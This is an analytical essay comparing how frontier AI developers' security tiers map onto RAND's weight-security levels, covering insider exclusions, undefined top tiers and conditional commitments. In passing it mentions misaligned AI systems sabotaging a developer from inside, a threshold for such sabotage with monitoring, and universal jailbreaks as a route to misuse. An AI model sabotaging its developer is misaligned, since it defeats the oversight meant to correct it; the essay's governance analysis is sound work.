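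Google DeepMind's new level 2+ falls somewhere between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. It targets insiders and well-resourced criminals, the attackers that SL3 should stop, and its protection against insiders sets it above SL2. But Google DeepMind keeps a separate level 3 above it, which may add protection against access by any one person acting alone. RAND includes a similar measure, approval by several people, in its SL3 benchmark. Google DeepMind also writes only that the extra measures in level 2+ are "designed to address risks" from these attackers, while RAND expects an SL3 system to be likely to stop them.

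Google DeepMind barely changed the reasons in the table when it raised the recommended level. It still argues that the people who would gain most from a model with weapons knowledge are unlikely to attempt theft at the level of OC3 groups. In version 3.0, this argument explained why level 2 was enough. It doesn't explain why the company now recommends extra protection against much the same kind of attacker. In the change log, the company says only that the purpose is to protect against non-state actors and insiders.

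Part of level 2+ may also describe what Google already does. The company lists background checks among the new tier's additional measures, but elsewhere in the same version calls them one of its baseline controls. Google DeepMind changed the level it recommends in the text, but its actual security may have improved a lot, a little or not at all. Rijo's headline nonetheless describes Google as raising security, and the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the company as committing to a higher standard.

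Google DeepMind now wants its security measures to prevent unauthorised modification of the weights as well as theft, and its examples for level 2+ now include checking training data for signs of tampering. RAND left training-data poisoning out of its list of attacks because it is unlikely to help anyone steal weights. In this respect, Google DeepMind's tiers cover more than the RAND levels with the same numbers.

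Under version 3.0's rules for accepting risk, a model was acceptable "if, for example," it met the conditions on deployment and security. Google DeepMind has since removed "for example", so the conditions now read as requirements. But the company can still judge a lower level of security adequate, and it has added "mitigations already in place" as a possible reason. The new tracked levels have no numbered security level. One of them reuses the first misalignment threshold almost word for word, so a model that reaches it needs only the security that Google DeepMind considers adequate.

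The higher tiers may not have been needed yet. In the Gemini 4 Argon report, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although parts of it were becoming automated. Google DeepMind's recommendation of level 3 depends on substantial acceleration, so its own assessment suggests that this model didn't need that level.

### Magic: measures without a level

Magic takes its measures from RAND's recommendations but doesn't say which level they are meant to achieve, whereas Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals and leaves the measures open. Magic's use of the recommendations doesn't help much in matching it to a RAND level, because RAND has recommendations for every level. A company could truthfully say that it follows RAND's recommendations after adopting only the easiest ones.

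An outsider could try to infer the level by matching Magic's measures to RAND's benchmarks. The benchmarks are cumulative, so the result would be the highest level whose whole list Magic covers. For example, a company that installs hardware to limit how fast data can leave, but has no insider threat programme, has adopted an SL4 measure without completing the SL3 list.

The passage METR quotes, in which Magic indicates which attackers it wants to stop, is a better starting point than comparing Magic's security measures with RAND's. Even a complete match wouldn't show how well Magic carries the measures out.

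### G42: the same numbers with different meanings

G42 has four "Security Mitigation Levels", which protect against theft of model weights, breaches of sensitive data and unauthorised access. The table shows G42's summary of each level next to the RAND level with the same number.

| Number | Attackers RAND wants the system to stop | G42's description | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No significant security risks; the model could be released as open source | Anyone can download an openly released model, so this is below SL1. |
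| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Access controls, red-teaming (test attacks by friendly hackers) and simulations of adversaries | The measures overlap with SL2, but their strength depends on who does the testing. RAND doesn't ask for an elite outside team until SL3. |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Encryption, access controls that involve several people, and zero-trust architecture, in which the system checks every request even from inside the company | RAND also asks for approval by several people at SL3, but it expects encrypted disks by SL2. G42's summary has no insider threat programme. |
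| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | "Maximum security measures" | There are no attackers or specific measures to compare. |
| 5 | The same institutions in their top-priority operations | No such level | G42's maximum has no counterpart here by number. |

G42's scale differs most from RAND's at the lowest level. G42's level 1 is for models that don't need protection, whereas SL1 already provides modest protection. RAND leaves such models off its scale because securing particular copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published it.

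No fixed rule converts G42's levels into RAND's. Subtracting one, so that G42's level 3 means SL2 and its level 4 means SL3, doesn't work for every measure. Approval by several people fits the RAND level with the same number as G42's. Encryption could fit almost any RAND level, since RAND doesn't ask for hardware that shields the weights during use until SL4.

G42's level 4 can mislead readers because it shares a number with RAND's SL4. A reader who equates the two would think G42 claims that its system would probably stop a state's standard operations. The phrase "maximum security measures" doesn't support that claim. It could mean the most that G42 can afford or the most that is compatible with running a business, and neither meaning specifies which attackers would fail. METR's comparison shows that a passage in G42's full framework indicates which attackers the company has in mind, and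 that passage is a fairer basis for placing the level.

G42 also planned to introduce its framework in phases, with basic security protocols in the first six months, larger-scale safeguards and monitoring in the next six, and continuous improvement after that. So for at least the first year, a level in the framework could describe security that G42 had yet to build. The company wrote the framework with METR and SaferAI, an organisation that rates such frameworks, so an assessment of it by either may not be fully independent.

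Level numbers can be confusing even within one company. G42 has a second set of levels from 1 to 4 for deployment, so "level 3" at G42 may refer to encrypted weights or to the gradual release of a model. Google DeepMind numbers its capability thresholds as well as its security tiers. It recommends security level 4 for a model that has reached "ML R&D automation level 1", which means the model can fully automate the work of the company's AI researchers.

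## How can a tier that names no RAND level be placed on the scale?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Amazon do not assign RAND levels to their security tiers. A reader can still place a tier on RAND's scale by working out which attackers it should stop. For dangerous models, the most specific of these tiers fall between SL2 and SL3. The vaguest could fit almost any level below SL5.

### The procedure

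1. List every attacker that the developer includes in the tier and every attacker that it excludes. Definitions and footnotes count as much as the summary.
2. Match each attacker to one of RAND's operational capacities by staff, time, budget and access. Names alone are unreliable, since "hacktivists" could mean one student with a free weekend (OC1) or ten professionals who work for months (OC3).
3. Find the highest capacity that the tier covers in full, along with all the capacities below it. The RAND level with the same number is the tier's level.
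4. Compare the tier's measures with RAND's benchmark for that level and for the next one up.

Step 3 is strict because a thief needs only one way in. A tier that covers nine-tenths of OC3 still leaves some OC3 attackers a way in, so it has not reached SL3.

Vague wording often fits more than one RAND level, and the tier's placement is then best given as a range. The range runs from the level the tier reaches on the strictest reasonable reading to the level it reaches on the most generous one.

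The measures in step 4 mostly affect how much confidence the placement deserves. They can't raise a tier above a level whose attackers the developer has explicitly excluded. If the developer doesn't specify any attackers, the measures are the only evidence, so the placement is weak.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, which consist of deployment standards against misuse and security standards against theft. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-2 is the default. The ASL-3 Security Standard applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to models that could fully replace an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

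Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026, so the placement below describes a past promise. The version is a good example because Anthropic lists both the attackers the tier covers and those it doesn't.

| Attacker | In scope for ASL-3? | Closest RAND class |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | Yes | OC1 to OC3, depending on skill and effort |
| Criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | Yes | OC2 when they take any easy victim, OC3 when they seriously target one company |
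| Terrorist organisations | Yes | Usually OC3 at most |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | Usually OC3 |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | OC2 or OC3, because they spend little on any one victim |
| Employees who have no access to systems that process the weights and can't request it | Yes | Part of OC3 |
| Employees who have such access or can request it for a limited time | No | The rest of OC3's insiders |
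| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | Mostly OC4 and OC5 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | No | OC4 |

ASL-3 fully covers OC1 and OC2. It also covers the criminal half of OC3 but only some of the insiders, so the tier falls between SL2 and SL3.

Anthropic's wording excludes the ten or so best-resourced non-state groups, but this doesn't affect the result, because SL3 doesn't require protection against them either. The exclusion of targeted state programmes hardly affects it. A poor state with a small hacking team might run an operation against Anthropic on an OC3 budget, and Anthropic's wording would exclude that operation because a state sponsored it. But defences that stop ten skilled criminals would probably also stop ten equally skilled government employees.

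ASL-3 falls below SL3 because it excludes some insiders from the threats it covers. Anthropic calls these employees "sophisticated" insiders, but defines the term by access alone, not by skill or training. Under this definition, an ordinary engineer with standing access to the weights is a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the accounts department is a basic one. RAND's insider has access but far less money, time and staff than a criminal syndicate, so the employees Anthropic excludes are the ones who best fit RAND's description.

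### How a footnote changed the level

Six weeks earlier, the same standard was close to SL3. In a footnote on employees in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic committed to controls against "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. A state that recruits an employee inside an AI company is usually running an OC4 operation, so SL3 would not require a defence against it. Version 2.1 therefore met SL3 on a generous reading, and on a stricter reading it fell short only because of the word "most".

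On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed the footnote to exclude everyone with access to the relevant systems. The main text of the standard still listed "internal employees" as in scope. The summary still described the tier as protection against non-state attackers, although a disgruntled employee is also a non-state attacker. A reader who compared only the tier names, the summaries or the main lists would have missed the change.

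Anthropic explained the change in the policy's change log. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it considers more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to comply with almost any harmful request) than through theft. It also argues that employees don't add much to the risk because few of them could steal a model. For the automation of research, its main concern was AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing weights.

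The argument about weapons is plausible as an estimate of likelihood, but it doesn't address how bad a theft would be. If one employee publishes the weights, everyone who can run the model gets it without safeguards. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak on its own servers, as its deployment standard requires it to do quickly, but it can't fix a stolen copy. Having few potential thieves reduces the chance of theft, but it also makes them easier to monitor, which weakens the case for leaving them out.

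### Checking ASL-3's measures

Anthropic's measures aren't enough to tell whether ASL-3 is closer to SL2 or SL3. The ASL-3 Security Standard has four criteria: a model of the threats, controls that follow industry security frameworks, plans for audits, and documentation of how the standard applies when a partner hosts the model. Under the second criterion, Anthropic expects to use encryption, physical security, supply chain checks, traps for intruders and limits on access to the weights. It also expects 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks.

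Parts of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard resemble RAND's SL3 benchmark. Anthropic expects periodic tests by independent, industry-renowned attackers, and RAND wants an elite outside team. But RAND wants that team to have access to the system's design and code, which Anthropic doesn't promise. The standard also doesn't commit Anthropic to having several people approve sensitive actions or to sweeping for planted devices. Anthropic could do both under broad headings such as "access management" and "physical security", so the standard is compatible with an SL3 programme but doesn't require one.

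The original ASL-3 was much easier to compare with RAND's benchmark. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic drew on RAND's then unpublished report and listed specific measures, including restricted central storage of the weights, indirect access through managed interfaces, sweeps of the premises, and controls that involve several people. All four also appear in RAND's SL3 benchmark. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy replaced this list with broader requirements and stated more clearly which attackers were in scope, which made the standard harder to compare with RAND's benchmarks but easier to compare with its goals.

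### Why ASL-3 is not SL3

The matching numbers in Anthropic's ASL levels and RAND's SL levels are misleading, because Anthropic uses its own scale, which covers misuse as well as theft. ASL-2 requires security that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", which is very close to RAND's wording for SL2. ASL-3 is less than one RAND level higher. Anthropic planned for ASL-4 to protect against theft by state-level adversaries, which would put it at SL4 or above, more than one RAND level above ASL-3.

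### OpenAI: practices without an attacker

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. The six security practices for High models, as METR quotes them, are threat modelling and risk management, defence in depth, access management, secure development and supply chain, operational security, and auditing and transparency.

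OpenAI doesn't say which attackers these practices must stop, so the first three steps of the procedure produce nothing. The six headings would suit an SL3 programme, but also a competent SL2 one. For example, "access management" could mean requiring a second factor with passwords, or preventing any single person from copying the weights.

OpenAI may well have a more precise target internally. For each safeguard against misuse, it identifies how the harm could happen, chooses a way to measure the safeguard's effectiveness and sets a threshold. OpenAI writes that it uses a similar method for security controls. That method should produce a list of attackers and a required chance of stopping them, which is almost exactly what a RAND goal contains. If OpenAI published both, the High tier would be much easier to place.

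The High tier no longer covers OpenAI's most dangerous models. On 1 September, OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, the first model to reach that level. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no list of security practices from which to place the Critical tier. OpenAI left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, which it expected to make before any model reached that level, and wrote only that they must withstand malicious people inside and outside the company as well as misaligned models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

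In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety and security practices align with laws in California and the EU. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Microsoft: almost RAND's own words

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk. High-risk models get security that is "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". RAND describes OC3 as cybercrime syndicates and insiders, so of the six developers' tiers, Microsoft's High tier most closely matches SL3.

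Microsoft's tier may still fall slightly short of SL3. RAND's definition of SL3 doesn't include the qualifier "most", and it isn't clear whether Microsoft's "most" applies to insiders as well as to criminal groups. Microsoft's "protective against" is also weaker than RAND's "can likely thwart". The measures Microsoft gives as examples would fit SL3: encrypted weights, several layers of controls, access to the most capable models' weights only for core research and for safety and security teams, and test attacks that imitate realistic thieves. However, Microsoft plans to use outside testers only "where appropriate".

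For critical-risk models, Microsoft promises its highest level of security but doesn't specify which attackers that security should stop. It says the practices still need work and investment. The likely requirements include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can move between the weights and the outside world. RAND lists such a hardware limit among its SL4 measures, but a system needs other measures too to reach SL4.

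Microsoft also writes that it uses RAND's security levels "as a benchmark" when it protects unreleased weights. Like Magic, it doesn't name a level, so the reference doesn't help place its tiers. Microsoft uses "benchmark" in the everyday sense, not in RAND's sense of a list of measures.

### xAI, Meta and Amazon

The wording for these three companies is what METR quoted in December 2025. A later revision would need a new placement.

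xAI writes that it has security sufficient to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Motivation says nothing about resources. A determined teenager is a motivated non-state actor, and so is a criminal syndicate with a million dollars. An employee who wants to sell the weights also fits the phrase. On the strictest reading xAI claims SL1, and on the most generous it claims SL3. Its verb is stronger than RAND's, since "prevent" leaves no room for failure where RAND writes only "likely". But the sentence describes xAI's present security and promises nothing for future models. The company adds that it has measures against large-scale distillation of its models' reasoning, which is also one of RAND's attack vectors.

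Meta has separate measures for models at moderate, high and critical risk. At the high level, only a core research team has access, and Meta adds protections "to prevent hacking or exfiltration" (exfiltration means moving data out of the company). At the critical level, access narrows to a small number of experts, but, unlike at the high level, Meta promises the protections only as far as they are technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A company could keep to this wording whether it decided that even ordinary SL3 measures cost too much or spent heavily and reached SL4. Meta's tier restricts who may access the weights, which helps against insiders, but does not specify which outside attackers it should stop.

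Amazon promises measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights of any model that crosses one of its critical thresholds. It describes its existing practices in more detail than the other five developers do. Weights under development on Amazon's cloud service are kept in isolated networks. Staff must belong to the right permission group and use a physical security token to get access. Amazon encrypts the models and keeps the keys in a certified key management service. Its servers also have "confidential computing properties".

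In RAND's benchmark, confidential computing is an SL4 measure, while encryption and strong authentication are SL2 measures. The Amazon passages that METR quotes don't mention SL3 measures such as an insider threat programme or approval by several people. Since each level also requires the measures of the levels below it, the passages support SL2 with some stronger parts. Amazon calls these practices "key elements", so it may well do more. The "Level 3" certification for its encryption keys refers to an American standard for cryptographic equipment and is unrelated to SL3 or ASL-3.

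### The placements

The ranges in this table come from applying the four steps to the published wording. Neither RAND nor the developers assigned them, and another reader could reasonably set some of them differently.

| Tier | Version or date of wording | RAND range (own reading) | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ASL-2 | 2.2, May 2025 | SL1 to SL2, probably SL2 | The wording nearly matches SL2, but "opportunistic attackers" could mean only amateurs. |
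| Anthropic ASL-3 | 2.1, March 2025 | SL2 to SL3, near SL3 | The tier covers organised crime and "most" insider risk. |
| Anthropic ASL-3 | 2.2, May 2025 | Above SL2 but below SL3 | The tier covers organised crime but excludes employees with access to the weights. |
| OpenAI High | 2, April 2025 | SL2 to SL3, weak evidence | OpenAI specifies no attacker, and its six practices fit either level. |
| OpenAI Critical | 2, April 2025 | None | OpenAI left the safeguards to a later update. |
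| Microsoft High | February 2026 | SL2 to SL3, near SL3 | The attackers match OC3 except for the word "most". |
| Microsoft Critical | February 2026 | SL2 to SL4 | The tier is at least as strong as High and will probably include some SL4 measures, but the list is unfinished. |
| xAI's single standard | December 2025 | SL1 to SL3 | "Motivated non-state actor" covers everyone from an amateur to a syndicate. |
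| Meta High | December 2025 | SL1 to SL3 | Meta limits access to a core team but doesn't specify an attacker. |
| Meta Critical | December 2025 | SL1 to SL4 | Cost can lower the level of protection without limit. |
| Amazon | December 2025 | SL2 to SL3, weak evidence | The measures are detailed, but Amazon specifies no attacker. |

A wider range means the text is less clear, and is not evidence of poor security. Meta might protect its models better than Microsoft does. But a theft by an ordinary criminal gang would call Microsoft's promise into question, whereas Meta has made no promise at its critical level that such a theft would call into question.

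Two of the developers also reserve the right to lower their requirements. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might do so if another developer reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI has a similar clause with tighter conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a system, judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which is a low minimum if that developer has published its weights.

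### What other comparisons assert

Most published comparisons, including those by METR and by Bengio and colleagues, assign no RAND levels and so stop before the third step.

An incomplete quotation or summary can change where a tier is placed. METR quotes the list of attackers in Anthropic's version 2.2, including "internal employees", but not the footnote that excludes employees with access. Anyone relying on that quotation would place ASL-3 at SL3. Anthropic's own summary has the same effect because it describes ASL-3 as high protection against non-state attackers without mentioning the exceptions.

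Side-by-side guides on discussion forums tend to repeat that summary. Some compare the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in three columns, with a single row for security that might list "access controls" for one company, "RAND-based" controls for another and "layered" security for the third. These entries describe a measure, a scale and a design principle, so a reader can't tell which company promises more. The guides also tend to treat Google DeepMind's tiers as RAND levels, although the company says only that they generally align. They are more cautious about capability thresholds, and some warn that it isn't clear how far the companies' terms are equivalent.

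A newsletter post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is more useful because it traces what each of OpenAI's thresholds triggers. High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls and, if OpenAI releases the model externally, safeguards against misuse. High capability in AI self-improvement triggers security controls. The post makes no claim about RAND levels, and OpenAI's text supports its main points. It also shows that not naming the attacker matters most for self-improvement, because security is the main response at High and readers know very little about that response unless they know whom it should stop.

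Modest correspondences are the best justified, such as the one between Microsoft's High tier and the attackers in OC3. The claim that ASL-3 is equivalent to SL3 has some support in version 2.1 but contradicts the footnote in version 2.2.

### One capability at seven developers

Comparing tiers by capability avoids some of these problems, because it starts from a danger and looks at how each company would respond. Suppose a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The table shows which tier this would trigger and whether that tier covers theft by an employee who already has access to the weights and theft by a criminal syndicate that targets the company. The thresholds for Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI follow the wording that METR quotes, and Google DeepMind's tier is from version 3.1.

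| Developer | Who must benefit from the model | Tier | Employee with access | Criminal syndicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2.2) | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | ASL-3 | Excluded | Covered |
| OpenAI (2) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | High | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind (3.1) | Actors with low to medium resources | Level 2+ | Measures "designed to address" the risk | Measures "designed to address" the risk |
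| Microsoft (2026) | People with a science education (High) or little skill (Critical) | High or Critical | Mostly covered at High | Mostly covered at High |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Depends on how much the model contributes | Fewer people have access at higher tiers | Not specified |
| Amazon | Non-experts, who must be able to produce and use the weapon reliably | Its single critical tier | Not specified | Not specified |
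| xAI | No threshold for ability | Its single standard | Covered only on a generous reading | Covered only on a generous reading |

Microsoft's and Anthropic's tiers look similar, and both mention insiders. The clearest difference is in how they treat employees with access. Microsoft promises protection against most insider threats for a model with this ability, whereas version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy explicitly did not cover the employees best placed to steal it.

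The companies also mean different things by a novice. Microsoft treats someone with a science education as medium-skilled, so it rates a model high risk if it meaningfully helps that person with a known weapon. The risk is critical if the model significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill. OpenAI rates a model only High if it helps a novice with a known weapon. It rates a model's biological capability Critical if the model helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole engineering process itself. A model that helps complete beginners could therefore trigger Microsoft's strictest tier but only the lower of OpenAI's two.

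The companies also measure the model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares it with the online resources of 2023, so their baselines stay fixed. Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and existing tools, and Microsoft also considers models whose weights anyone can download, so their baselines rise as public tools improve. A new model could therefore need stronger security at OpenAI but not at Microsoft if a freely available model already gives a novice most of the same help.

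There is a reasonable case for both a moving and a fixed baseline. A moving baseline lets developers avoid spending money to guard abilities that anyone can download, while a fixed one ensures that a series of small steps can't add up to a large danger without triggering stronger protection.

xAI's approach doesn't fit the comparison well. METR quotes its criterion for releasing a model, which is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how often the model refuses, not what it knows. A model could pass because it refuses reliably, even though it could give a novice excellent instructions. Someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away, so a good score doesn't reduce the need for security.

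Differences in security between developers matter even to a company with strong protection. A novice who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model, and a thief who plans to sell or publish one can choose the company that is easiest to rob. If several developers have equally capable models, the chance that one leaks depends most on the least protected copy. Microsoft's promise about insiders does little good if an employee elsewhere can steal a model with the same knowledge.

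## Where do developers stop short of protection against states?

Developers stop short of promising protection against states in three ways. Some exclude states from the attackers a tier must stop, as Anthropic did in ASL-3 with state programmes that specifically target the company. Some don't specify which attackers their top tier must stop, as with Microsoft's Critical tier, so a reader can't tell whether it covers states. Others describe the protection needed against a state attacker, but make their own adoption of it depend on other companies. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends its level 4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, but addresses the recommendation to the whole field.

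An exclusion is the easiest to interpret because readers learn which attacks could succeed. An undefined tier is harder to rely on because the developer will probably define it when a dangerous model is close and strict rules would be most burdensome. A conditional standard specifies a security level but might never take effect.

Anthropic excluded states from the attackers ASL-3 covers and left ASL-4 undefined for more than two years. Since February 2026, it has recommended security close to SL4 for the whole industry but has not committed to meeting that standard on its own.

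### Anthropic's undefined ASL-4

When Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, it "intentionally left the later ASLs (ASL-4 and beyond) largely undefined", according to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). It hoped to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. It also expected that a company might be unable to provide some of the later protections alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

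In March 2025, Anthropic specified that ASL-3 would no longer be enough for a model that could either dramatically accelerate AI progress or substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2026, version history). Anthropic planned for ASL-4 to stop state-level thieves, but it didn't publish a list of measures for the tier.

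The undefined tier still mattered because Anthropic would have to pause if it couldn't protect a model from states once that became necessary. In version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures.

The promise had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces it through the earlier versions of the policy. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, a competitor's weaker protections could be enough. The exception was in a footnote, but it made Anthropic's commitment on state attackers conditional well before 2026.

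### What Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has a table with separate columns for the company's own plans and its recommendations to the industry. Two of the table's four thresholds call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The table below gives the parts that concern security.

| Threshold | Recommendation to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
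|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| New chemical or biological weapons: the model can replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Roughly SL4, depending on the attackers | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider range of uses |
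| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: the model could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Internal restrictions and monitoring; no RAND level | Report on the models' abilities and on monitoring |
| Automated research: the model can do, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Roughly SL4, depending on the attackers; controls on insiders with the most access, including the chief executive | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats |

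For known weapons, Anthropic's plan is stronger than its recommendation for the industry, since ASL-3 covers organised criminals as well as opportunists. For new weapons, the plan is more than one RAND level weaker than the recommendation, because ASL-3, as version 2.2 defined it, falls between SL2 and SL3.

For automated research, Anthropic plans "moonshot" projects to find unusual ways to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched them by 2 April 2026 and then set more detailed goals for them. The goals are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Because the goals only call for research, Anthropic could carry out every project and still remain below SL4.

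The recommendation also doesn't strictly require SL4. A developer should make a "strong argument" that theft of its weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic estimates that this would probably take SL4, but another developer could argue that less is enough. Anthropic prefers this approach because it found specific lists of controls for future models too rigid, but it acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what counts as good protection.

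The definition of automated research affects when the recommendation applies. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so a ninefold yearly improvement would become 81-fold.

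In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count as dramatic acceleration, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This definition is reasonable for detecting runaway acceleration but is a poor guide to the risk of theft, because a state with fewer good researchers might benefit greatly from a model that only keeps Anthropic's own progress steady.

### The exemption for rivals

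Anthropic would base the required level on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Parties inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". The idea is that a stolen model is less dangerous in the hands of someone bound by the same safety rules.

With this exemption, the recommendation could end up above or below SL4. RAND classifies attackers by their resources, regardless of what agreements they have signed. If every leading cyber power joined the regime, criminal gangs might be the strongest attackers left, and SL3 might be enough. If one stayed out and made stealing Anthropic's weights a top priority, SL4 would be too weak. A member could also cheat, such as by stealing a model for its military, so the soundness of the exemption depends on how well members can check on one another.

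Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on its competitors. Most apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong safety argument in line with its recommendations. It will delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
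- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. This applies to less capable models too.

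These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor has weak security. Anthropic would then have no duty to reach SL4, although it cites a similar situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. The two commitments to delay also don't cover a model that can help design new biological weapons but can't automate research.

Google DeepMind's exception for matching comparable models could work the same way, so each company could stay below SL4 because of the other.

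### Does one company's security help if others are weak?

Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action. The danger to society depends on every developer, so a careful company that pauses to build protections may let less careful ones take the lead. The careful company would then lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

Nevo makes a similar argument about security spending. A company that invests heavily falls behind competitors that don't, and it bears only part of the harm if its systems are compromised. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw for use in wartime, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

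Strong security at one developer does more good when other developers have it too. Suppose three developers have equally capable models and a state tries to steal each one, with a 50 percent chance of success each time. The chance that it gets at least one is 87.5 percent. If one developer cuts the chance of theft from its own systems to 10 percent, the overall chance falls only to 77.5 percent. If the other two are already at 10 percent, the same improvement cuts the overall chance from 59.5 percent to about 27 percent. These numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent.

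The calculation assumes that the three models are equally useful to the thief. If one company has a much better model, a thief can't get an equally capable one by stealing from a less secure competitor. Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead reflects this.

An adversary who steals weights could also erase years of technological advantage and make the race between developers worse, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. If Anthropic wants to stay ahead so that it can do safety research, it has a reason to protect its weights whatever its competitors do.

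The collective-action argument is therefore a good reason for a company not to promise an indefinite pause on its own, but a weaker reason to leave its security below SL4 until others act. As an intermediate commitment, Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for the goals in Anthropic's roadmap. This would cost far less than a pause and would not depend on competitors.

### Does the difficulty of SL5 excuse a company from SL4?

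Anthropic also argues that the protections it once planned for its higher tiers might be impossible without collective action. As an illustration, it cites RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

That judgement doesn't show that SL4 is impossible. RAND's statement about feasibility concerned only SL5, where the attacker's budget is up to a hundred times larger than at SL4. Anthropic might reasonably have cited that statement as an objection to a future ASL-5, or to an ASL-4 that had to stop every state operation, but it is poor support for declining to commit to SL4.

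Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, writes in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that most people understood ASL-4 to require protection against state-backed programmes. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the use of models enough to have a similar effect.

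This is the estimate of an experienced insider, but Karnofsky gives no separate schedule or cost for SL4. The post quotes the same RAND passage when discussing what would happen if weights became a top target for the best-resourced states. The quotation fits there because such an attacker belongs to SL5, but it raises a problem for Anthropic's recommendation. A model that can automate AI research is the kind of target that a leading state might make a top priority. The difficulty of SL5 matters only if a state does so, and SL4 isn't designed to stop that state.

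Karnofsky also questions whether weight security deserves so much priority. The work toward ASL-3 concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect against a wider range of threats. This is an argument about how to spend a limited security budget, and it doesn't reduce the harm if a state steals the weights.

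### Criticism of the change and Anthropic's defence

Williams and Freund find that Anthropic has weakened its future security commitments while leaving its existing protections in place. Anthropic used to promise strong protection but reserved the right to lower it if competitors did less. It now promises weaker protection, which it will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The change matters even though the old policy allowed an exception, because a company that has to justify lowering its standard is under more pressure than one that never had to meet it.

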